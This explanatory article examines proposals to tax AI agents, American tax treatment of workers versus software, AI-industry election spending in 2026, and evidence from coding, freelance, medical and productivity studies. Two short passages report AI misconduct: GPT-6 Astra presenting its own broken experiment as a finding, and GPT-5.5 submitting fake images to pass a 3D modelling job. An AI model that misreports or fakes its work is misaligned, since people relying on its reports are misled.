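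Khanna credits the idea to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. An employer who hires a person pays payroll tax and usually health insurance, while an employer who uses an agent pays neither. In the clip that PolitiQuote's *Ro Khanna* transcribes, he uses the example of hiring an assistant at the radio network NPR. He would tax tokens to fund "Work for America", a federal jobs programme for people leaving school or college, who might open parks, teach, care for children or work in government. He put the cost at about $50 billion a year and modelled the programme on the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that hired about 8 million people from 1935. If each job cost $50,000 a year in pay and materials, that budget would cover a million jobs at a time.

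Nine days after the podcast, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, published a more detailed design in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026). He proposed taxing both the number of tokens and the computing power used to train and run AI models. AI providers would pay the tax, at a higher rate when the user is a large corporation. The money would fund a jobs programme like the one Khanna wants. Casar wants the rate to rise or fall so that the programme creates jobs as fast as AI removes them. He compares this with the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telephone service for poor households through a charge on phone companies that regulators adjust every quarter.

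Casar prefers this to a tax on profits because employers may dismiss workers before AI companies earn any. He admits that the mass layoffs he fears may not come, but says he would rather have an unneeded jobs programme than be unprepared. His adjustable rate would require the government to know how many jobs AI has destroyed, and economists struggle to separate AI from other causes of layoffs. The telephone subsidy doesn't have this problem, because regulators can add up what it costs. Neither Khanna in the interview nor Casar in the article proposed a tax rate.

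### How American taxes treat a worker and an agent

The payroll tax that Khanna has in mind pays for Social Security, the state pension, and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The employer's share is 7.65% of most salaries. On a salary of $100,000 it comes to $7,650, and the employee pays the same amount again out of her wages. A firm that spends $100,000 on AI services pays no payroll tax on them. It can deduct either expense from its taxable profit, and it can deduct the payroll tax as well. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a profitable firm faces these costs:

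| | Employee | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or price | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,650 | $0 |
| Corporate tax saved through deductions | $22,607 | $21,000 |
| Cost after tax | $85,043 | $79,000 |

The employee therefore costs the firm about $6,040 more after tax, even though she and the AI company charge the same price. Health insurance would widen the gap, but it is a tax-favoured part of her pay, since neither she nor the firm pays payroll tax on the employer's contribution. The AI company also pays payroll tax on its own engineers, so some of the $100,000 is taxed this way indirectly.

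In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour across the whole economy at an effective rate of between 25.5% and 33.5%, counting taxes on both the employer and the worker. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. They calculated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%, because firms would stop automating tasks that people could do at a lower true cost.

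The rate on equipment is so low largely because firms can deduct its cost early. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on a machine that will bring in just enough, in today's money, to cover its price. If the firm can deduct the whole price at once, it saves $21,000 in tax, so the machine costs it only $79,000. The government later takes 21% of the $100,000 the machine earns, which leaves $79,000. The firm still breaks even, as it would without the tax. If it borrowed the money, it can also deduct some of the interest, and the tax system may end up subsidizing the purchase. In 2025 Congress made the immediate deduction permanent for most equipment, including servers in data centres.

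These estimates support Khanna's complaint that the tax system favours machines, but they don't fully support his slogan. He spoke to Krugman both of "neutralizing" the tax code and of taxing agents more than workers. A tax of 7.65% on AI services would match the employer's payroll tax. Making the total tax on agents higher than the total tax on workers would need a further reason, such as the harm that layoffs do to towns and families. Acemoglu and his co-authors offer one, because they find that an extra tax on automation helps if Congress can't fix the taxes on labour and capital directly. But their figures cover equipment and software in general and predate the current generation of agents.

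Even a tax at the same rate would save few jobs if agents are as cheap as Andreessen thinks. Suppose an agent does the $100,000 employee's work for $20,000. A 7.65% tax adds $1,530 to its price, and the firm still saves more than $86,000 before corporate tax. The tax on the agent would have to exceed 438% to make the employee cheaper. Tax policy matters most when the machine is barely cheaper than the person. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies because they displace workers without making the economy much more productive.

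### Objections to an AI tax

A tax on agents would need a legal definition of an agent. When Bill Gates suggested taxing robots in 2017, the economist Lawrence Summers asked why anyone would single them out, since airport check-in machines, word processors and mobile banking had also replaced workers. Khanna and Casar avoid part of this problem by taxing tokens, which providers already count to bill their largest customers. But the tax office couldn't distinguish tokens used to help a student with homework from tokens used to replace a paralegal.

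Token counts are also easy to manipulate. An AI company could redesign its system so that each token covers more text, and owe less tax for the same work. A flat charge would fall unevenly. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million and double the price of one that costs $1. Casar added computing power to his tax to stop companies from manipulating the token count. This might also help with firms that download a free model and run it on their own machines. They have no outside provider to bill, so the firm itself would have to count as the provider.

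Many economists also object to taxing the things that businesses use in production. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with good enough taxes on what people earn and buy should not tax these inputs. Taxing an input makes firms choose a more expensive way to produce the same goods, which leaves the country with less to share. On this view, Congress should let firms automate and then tax the incomes of those who gain.

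The usual reply is that governments can't identify every winner and loser and compensate each one, so a tax on the machine may be a practical substitute. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022), by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, studies this case and estimates that the best tax on robots in the United States would be between 1% and 3.7% of their value. That supports taxing automation, but at a rate well below the employer's payroll tax. A government that mainly wants to treat people and machines alike could also cut the payroll tax. That would avoid the need to define an agent, but the government would have to find the money for pensions elsewhere.

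Casar responds to the charge that his tax would slow the adoption of AI by calling this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have longer to adapt. That is reasonable if the transition is painful, though the delay would also hold back useful products. It also conflicts with his aim of raising money, because a tax high enough to stop firms from replacing workers would collect little. Raising Khanna's $50 billion at a rate of 7.65% would require about $650 billion a year in taxable AI services, more than twice what Rampell said businesses spend on all their software. If AI services brought in $300 billion, the rate would have to be about 17%.

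Both congressmen also discuss foreign competition, mainly from China. Khanna told Krugman that China was becoming more cautious too. He said that some courts there had ruled against AI-based layoffs and that almost 18% of young Chinese were unemployed. He thinks American companies should compete on safety and privacy. Casar rejects a "race to the bottom" that leaves workers in both countries worse off.

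These replies give reasons to pursue the goal, but they don't address how the tax would avoid driving business abroad. That depends largely on what Congress taxes. If it taxes AI services sold to American customers, a Chinese or French provider pays as much as an American one, just as sales tax applies to imported goods. If it taxes computing power where the servers are located, companies can avoid the tax by training their models in another country. Casar's plan covers both training and use, and the tax on training would be easier to escape.

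### Andreessen Horowitz's money in the 2026 elections

Any tax on AI would have to pass a Congress that a16z has spent heavily to influence. Most of its money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In May the firm was the largest donor of the midterm campaign, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*, and Common Dreams put the total from the firm and its founders at $115 million. By 21 October the news agency AFP counted a little over $113 million in an analysis that ran in Hürriyet Daily News as *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*. The similar totals suggest that a16z gave little after the spring. By that October count, Elon Musk had given more than $365 million.

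AFP found that $50 million had gone to Leading the Future, $46.8 million to Fairshake, which supports the cryptocurrency industry, and $12 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI that would override state laws. Its rival, Public First, favours stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit tied to Public First on condition that the money not go to elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

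The two sides fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The sums in the table below for this and other AI contests come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), and those for Fairshake and its allies come from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

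| Contest | Who spent | Amount and purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future's Republican arm | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
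| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future's Democratic arm | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |
| Ohio, Senate | Crypto groups, led by Fairshake | $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown | Brown won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Fairshake | Almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |

Bores's defeat was a limited victory for a16z. Public First had spent about $15 million on his behalf, so more outside AI money supported him than opposed him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews attacked her opponent over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline".

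After the New York primary, the AI groups became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. People who follow campaign finance told him the groups had realized how unpopular the industry was. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. Earlier, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted crypto and AI groups together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote.

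*Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) described a very good night for Democrats everywhere, and the party's success explains much of how candidates backed by AI money fared. Leading the Future's Republicans lost in South Carolina and Montana, while its Democrat won in Florida, where the losing Republican had support from Public First. Sataua found that most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which AI network had paid for their adverts. Some voters may still have punished candidates for taking AI money. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day.

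Khanna survived a smaller campaign against him. He told Krugman that opponents of a wealth tax he supports had put more than $1 million behind a Democratic challenger in his June primary. He won 62% of the vote to the challenger's 6%.

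## Whether AI agents match the best human workers

Andreessen's forecast for jobs and Khanna's plan to tax agents both assume that agents can do a large share of skilled work. On the podcast, Andreessen said each of a programmer's 20 agents was "as good as the best programmer in the world" and that programmers who use them are 20 times more productive. The claim about the agents' skill and the claim about productivity need separate tests. A programmer with 20 brilliant agents may get much less than 20 times as much done, because a person still has to decide what to build and check the results. Even mediocre agents could save a lot of time on tedious but easy tasks.

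### What Torvalds and Carmack said

To support his claim, Andreessen cited Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, and John Carmack, the lead programmer of the games Doom and Quake. Their best-known statements on the subject are favourable to AI but narrower than his.

In January 2026 Torvalds published AudioNoise, a hobby project for guitar effects. He had used Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to write a tool that displays the audio signal. In a note on the change, he said the result was much better than he could do by hand. But the tool was in Python, and he explained that he knew more about analog filters than about Python, "and that's not saying much". His comparison was therefore limited to a language he hardly uses and a program nobody depends on. A couple of months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, he had recommended this way of programming to beginners but warned that it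 could be a terrible idea for code that somebody has to maintain.

Carmack compared AI to earlier power tools in April 2025, after a critic attacked a Microsoft demonstration in which a model generated a version of Quake II. The earlier tools had already made his first skill, assembling machine code by hand, irrelevant. He expected AI to take the best developers to "even greater heights" and let small teams do more, but he also expected dedicated teams to keep making far better games than anyone could get from a prompt. He thought jobs in game development could follow the pattern of farming, where a few people now do all the work, or that of social media, which has supported many more creators.

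Carmack's view is close to Andreessen's idea of a universal superpower. In these statements, neither man ranked an agent among the best programmers in the world. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they were discussing, so they may think more highly of agents now.

### Tests of programming

Agents do best against top programmers when the problem has a clear target. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems set at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11. In *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, Faisal (2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a newer test that compares agents with specialists. Researchers at Berkeley collected 48 computer science papers along with their code, then deleted the part that implemented each paper's main idea. An agent had five hours, without internet access,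 to write a replacement that worked better than the original. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, two Google models on 26 each and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 22.

Those results are impressive, because the people who wrote the deleted code were experts on exactly that problem. But they had also done some of the agent's work by finding a question worth answering, building the surrounding program and showing that a solution existed. Programmers in ordinary jobs often start with a vague request and have to work out what the person wants.

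Cognition, a coding-agent company backed by a16z, tries to test this with FrontierCode. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They used projects they maintain, where they decide whether to merge proposed changes into the official code. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the prompts are informal and leave out things a good colleague would notice. For example, if a prompt reports a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the program, the agent should fix it in both places. The marking also covers whether the agent reuses existing code, follows the project's conventions and writes tests that would catch real faults.

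Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October, at 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2. A solution gets zero if it fails any of the "blocking" criteria. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presented the original version, describes these as faults that a maintainer would treat as hard stops. A solution that passes them all earns a weighted share of the available points, so the score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. For example, a model that passes the blocking criteria on 60 tasks out of 100 and earns 82% of the points on those scores 49%. If every task counts equally, Fable must have passed them on at least 49.1% of tasks, and probably on more.

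The standard is also stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because the checks found subtle mistakes in the human code. The published scores compare models only with one another, so they don't show how a first-rate programmer would do with the same short prompts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress and reviews other organizations' benchmarks, gave the previous version a verdict of "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

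Cognition describes software engineering by agents as "far from solved", though it has little reason to make agents like its own look bad. It says models misjudge what users want and overlook the long-term effects of a change, so people have to step in.

A small test on private business software supports the same conclusion. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used ten tasks from the code of real companies, which models could not have seen on the public internet. The tasks included work on billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems. Eight combinations of model and software each attempted every task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%). Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and newer models would probably do better, but a company could not leave its billing to a programmer who failed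 that often.

Some experienced users disagree with this picture. The AI engineering publication Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, ran more than 20 billion tokens through it on practical jobs and counted it among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Such testers know what a model is like to work with, which benchmarks can miss. But they also choose the jobs, write unusually good instructions and know when to start again. A capable engineer is also a lower standard than the best programmer in the world. On present evidence, agents beat most programmers, and sometimes the leading specialists, on problems with a measurable goal. They are much less dependable at writing code that has to fit into a large program other people will maintain.

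### Two tests of paid work

Andreessen said that agents would spread from programming to "every other job". Results from two well-known tests of paid work seem to conflict on how far away that is. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals in 44 occupations compare a model's work with an experienced colleague's, without knowing which is which. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.5 had won or tied about 85% of these comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the same model produced acceptable work 6.3% of the time.

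The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the index, which the nonprofit developed with the data company Scale. Human judges compare each piece of work by an AI agent with what a paid professional delivered and assess whether a client would accept it. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July update, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork and were worth more than $144,000 in total.

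| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides and other files from office and professional jobs | 3D models, building designs, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps |
| Time a professional needs | About 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average; half take under 11.5 hours |
| What the judges decide | Which of two unlabelled pieces of work is better | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work |
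| GPT-5.5's result | About 85% wins or ties | 6.3% accepted |

Longer projects may explain part of the gap, though 新智元 reported that this index did not follow the usual pattern of AI doing worse on jobs that take people longer. The type of work probably matters more. A language model can write and review a legal memo as text, but to check an animation or a 3D model, an agent has to open the file in specialist software, view it from several sides and spot what a client would notice. A freelance project may also require several consistent files, and one corrupt file can make the whole delivery useless. On GDPval, a model can win by being somewhat better organized or more thorough than one particular professional.

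Neither test covers a whole job, because someone has already spoken to the client, collected the files and written the instructions. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expected AI with better scores to be more useful, but warned that even a high score would not mean that AI could automate a profession.

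The freelance results are improving quickly. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In July 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. Part of the jump came from the set-up, in which another agent played the client, checking the files against the instructions and sending the work back until it found no more faults or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had up to $150 to spend per project, compared with $50 for the others. American export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later and may well do better.

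The two tests also don't establish which jobs matter most. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They argue that the strongest models will have most of their effect in a few valuable fields, and built a test of 206 tasks in 11 of them, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, the field in which Andreessen says agents already equal the best person alive.

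### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI gave agents tasks from its own office and marked their work by the standards it applies to staff. The October test used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

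Work that scores 65% is less useful than the score suggests, because the missing 35% may include the most important part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limits too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The report was neat, but anyone who relied on it would have drawn a false conclusion. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement.

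Epoch repeated the exercise in November with the two models that led its general index of AI ability and four others. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard for an employee. Epoch is a small organization whose researchers do unusual work, so an insurance office might get different results. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and its staff now partly leave that step to AI.

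### What productivity trials have found

To measure how much a programmer gains from using an agent, researchers need to compare people's work with and without AI, not test an agent working alone. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

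That result is now mainly of historical interest because the developers used early-2025 tools. It still matters that skilled people misjudged the tools' effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points. Andreessen's figure of 20 comes from a community where people often compare impressions of how AI affects their work.

METR ran another trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought they probably understated the time saved, because the trial had begun to lose the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did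 not want to do them without it. Their reluctance is evidence that they find the tools valuable. But both estimates were far below the 95% reduction in time that would make a programmer 20 times faster.

A METR analysis from the same month came closer. METR used a language model to estimate how long people would have needed to do the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR called this a soft upper bound, because staff use Claude Code on the tasks that suit it best and ask it for things they would never have done by hand. The person with the largest savings averaged a little over two agents running at once, far fewer than Andreessen's 20.

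Studies inside companies have found useful but smaller gains. In experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, those who got an early coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. In late 2025 the economist Suproteem Sarkar found that companies merged 39% more changes after the coding program Cursor made its agent the default. The moderate rise in new apps that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found is also far smaller than one would expect if many programmers had become 20 times more productive.

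All of this work predates the strongest current models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The older trials therefore probably understate what a good programmer can gain from AI today, but they give no reason to think that the typical gain is 20 times.

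### Why lines of code mislead

The number of lines written per hour is a poor measure of a programmer's output, so watching 20 agents produce code quickly can easily give a misleading impression of a twentyfold gain. One program can take 500 lines to do what another does in 50, and the shorter one is usually easier to understand and repair. A programmer who copies a piece of code into ten places writes more than one who puts it in a single place and refers to it, but then has ten copies to fix if the code turns out to be wrong.

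Some of the best programming work reduces the amount of code. In 1982, managers at Apple asked programmers to fill in a weekly form with the number of lines they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the Lisa computer's graphics software, making it almost six times faster and about 2,000 lines shorter. He entered −2,000, and the managers soon stopped asking him to fill in the form.

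A study by Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, presented at a software conference in 2026, compared 807 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor with similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months that gain had disappeared, but automatic checks were still finding about 30% more potential problems, and the code was about 41% more complex. The researchers also found that this extra complexity later slowed the projects down. Newer agents may write cleaner code, but counting lines would not measure that improvement.

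Counting merged changes is somewhat better, since a person or an automatic test has approved them. But a developer can raise the count by splitting one change into five. The most useful measures track results, such as how many features customers use and how often the software fails, though many things besides AI affect those.

### Thirty seconds per report

A programmer whose 20 agents each report every ten minutes has 30 seconds for each report. SmartBear, which sells reviewing software, found in a 2006 study of code reviews at the network company Cisco that people missed many more defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, a reviewer reads about four lines in 30 seconds.

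If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can keep up with only two such agents. To supervise 20, that person would need each agent to work for 100 minutes between reports. The strongest models take longer on hard problems. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task. At that speed, one person could supervise nine agents with five minutes for each report, or 20 agents with two minutes and 15 seconds for each. However, an agent that has worked for 45 minutes has usually produced more to check than one that has worked for ten.

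Companies had run into this limit before agents became common. In 2025 the software firm Faros AI analysed data from more than 10,000 developers and found that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes, while the time spent on reviews rose by 91%. Programmers can avoid some of this reviewing by writing automatic tests. If a thousand tests cover how a payment system should behave, a reviewer can concentrate on the changes that fail or that the tests don't cover. Tests work well for checking a calculation with a known answer, but less well for catching a confusing screen or a misunderstood request.

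Reviewing also takes skill that people may not acquire if agents do the writing. In a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish significantly faster. They did worst on finding errors, which is a large part of supervising agents.

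### How much faster the whole job gets

Besides writing code, programmers find out what users need, plan the design, investigate failures, review colleagues' work and attend meetings. In 2025 the consultancy Bain estimated that writing and testing code took 25% to 35% of the time between an idea and a finished product.

If a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week (30%) writing code and agents make that part 20 times faster, it takes 36 minutes. The other 28 hours stay the same, so the week's work takes 28.6 hours, which is about 1.4 times faster. If checking the agents' code adds four hours, the gain falls to about 1.2 times. Even if the code appeared instantly and needed no checking, the whole job would be only 1.43 times faster.

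Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If agents take over a share p of the work and do it s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. With s = 20, the gain depends on how much of the job agents can take over:

| Share of the job that becomes 20 times faster | Gain for the whole job |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times |
| 95% | 10.3 times |
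| 100% | 20 times |

The table helps explain why programmers report such different gains. Someone who builds a small program alone, for fun, has no meetings and no old code to protect, so writing code may be 90% of the work. That person could accurately report a sevenfold gain. An engineer at a bank could use the same agent equally well and gain much less.

The calculation also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If code takes little time to write, a team might build three versions of a product and let customers choose, instead of spending weeks debating one design. It would then spend more of its time on tasks that agents speed up. The team gains from this, but dividing old hours by new ones doesn't measure the gain well, because the extra versions are worth less than the one the team would have built anyway.

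### When agents also plan and review

The whole job gets 20 times faster only if agents also take over planning and review. Andreessen expects them to, with some agents managing others. If agents handle 95% of the job without any human time, the programmer can do a 40-hour week's work in two hours. The 30-second limit also disappears, because the programmer sees only the few questions that the managing agents can't settle.

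The freelance tests suggest that agents can help review work but can't yet be trusted with the final decision. Fable 5's work improved when one agent criticized another. But when the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI ones, the AI judges put GPT-5.5's success rate at almost three times the true level and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times, 新智元 reported. Even if the AI judges had approved every GPT-5.5 project that humans accepted, nearly two thirds of their approvals would have been wrong. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of the finished object, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape.

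An agent that reviews another's work often has the same weaknesses, particularly if both run on the same model. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but a colleague who knows the customer is less likely to share a programmer's misunderstanding of the request. Similarly, if a managing agent made GPT-6 Astra's mistake in the Epoch experiment while planning, it could pass a false finding to 20 other agents. All of them might then work on the wrong problem, even if their work was excellent.

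Progress here could be fast, because the same improvements that make an agent a better worker can make it a better judge. Companies can also start with jobs where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. A firm might let agents redesign an internal dashboard overnight unsupervised, while a person still approves every change to its payroll system. The gain would then vary widely within one company, so a single multiplier would describe it poorly.

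### Whether AI beats 99.99% of doctors

Andreessen named medicine on the podcast as one of the next fields. In July 2026 he went further and endorsed the claim that AI is better than 99.99% of doctors. Taken literally, this means that only about 100 of the roughly one million doctors in the United States would be better than AI.

The strongest evidence in his favour appeared in October, when Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

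Microsoft described how such a test works when it released an early version in 2025. The doctor or the system first sees a short summary, such as a patient's age and main symptom. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or system asks a specific question or orders a medical test. Each medical test has a price, so ordering everything is expensive. This format is harder than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to decide what to find out. MAI-DxO has one language model play several roles, including keeping a ranked list of possible diseases, picking the medical tests that would best distinguish between them, and looking for evidence against the top-ranked disease.

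A gap of 47 percentage points on hard cases is too large to dismiss, and the emergency results show that it isn't confined to rare diseases. But these figures compare MAI-DxO with an average. They don't show how many of the doctors beat it, and a study would need far more of them to assess the best one in 10,000. The doctors were also generalists. A family doctor who suspects a rare blood disorder sends the patient to a specialist, who knows those diseases much better.

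Simulated cases also leave out much of what doctors do. Somebody has already examined the patient, noticed the faint rash and described it in medical language. A real patient may be frightened, forget to mention a medicine or bring up the most important symptom only when leaving. Most people who visit a family doctor have something common that will pass, whereas each of the journal's cases has a confirmed and usually serious diagnosis. A test of such cases can't measure how often a system would alarm healthy people. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a system detects every case but also wrongly suspects 1% of the other patients. Among 1,000 patients, it would find the sick one and send about ten healthy ones for further tests.

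A trial from the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, shows how much the conversation between user and model matters. Nearly 1,300 members of the public read about a medical situation and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the same descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using those models named one less than 35% of the time, which was no better than people who used search engines or any other method they chose. Some users left out important details, and others ignored a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and today's ask better questions, but the models' scores on complete case notes would not have predicted how poorly people did when using them.

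AI has also helped in real clinics, but this evidence fits Andreessen's picture of doctors working with agents better than it fits the claim about 99.99% of doctors. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that read their notes and warned them about possible mistakes, and the clinicians decided what to do. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Slightly fewer of these clinicians' patients later said they were not feeling better, but the difference could be due to chance.

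## What employers gain and lose when workers never fall ill or complain

Andreessen's list of things a bot never does is about dependability, which tests of programming or diagnosis don't measure. An employer might prefer an AI agent that does slightly worse work than people if those people are often absent or expensive to keep content. American statistics can be used to estimate roughly what two items on the list, illness and complaints, cost employers, and both costs are small compared with wages. But complaints also give a firm information, and it may be worse off later without them.

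### Hours lost to illness

In 2025 full-time American employees lost 1.1% of their working hours to illness or injury, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In computer and mathematical jobs the figure was 0.8%. On a 40-hour week, that is about 23 hours a year for the average employee and 17 for someone in a computer or mathematical job.

If an employee loses a share L of her hours to illness, a worker who is never ill supplies 1 ÷ (1 − L) times as many. Employees lose 1.1% of their hours this way, so a worker who never falls ill supplies about 1.1% more. Including parental leave, childcare problems, jury service and similar absences raises the gain to 1.7%. The Bureau also publishes a figure of 3.2%, but that is the share of employees who missed some work in a given week, and on average they missed only about half the week.

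These figures miss some lost work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Absence rates and industry, 2005* (2006) counts an absence only if it brings a full-time employee's week below 35 hours, so an afternoon at the dentist may not appear. The figures also miss people who come to work ill or hungover and get little done, who are closer to what Andreessen meant by drunk and high. Britain's Office for National Statistics reports a higher loss, 2.0% of hours in 2025, or 4.4 days per worker. Even at that rate, perfect health would add only about 2% to hours worked.

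The cost to employers is similarly modest. About 80% of private-sector workers had paid sick leave in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer costs per hour worked for employee benefits* (2026) put the cost of that leave at 50 cents per hour worked, averaged over all private-sector employees. That is about 1% of employers' total labor cost, including wages, insurance and payroll tax, which was $46.89 an hour in June, according to the bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026).

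Employers gain far more from an AI agent's ability to work at night than from its never getting sick. A week has 168 hours, so an agent that runs all the time is available 4.2 times as long as someone who works 40. The employer benefits from all of those extra hours only if there is enough useful work to do overnight and somebody can check it in the morning.

### What complaints cost

Most HR complaints never leave the company, so nobody has a national count of them. The nearest official figure comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. Employees must file a charge with the agency before they can sue under most of these laws. According to the EEOC's *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026), the agency received 88,201 new charges in the 2025 fiscal year and recovered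 almost $660 million for 17,680 people, an average of about $37,000 each.

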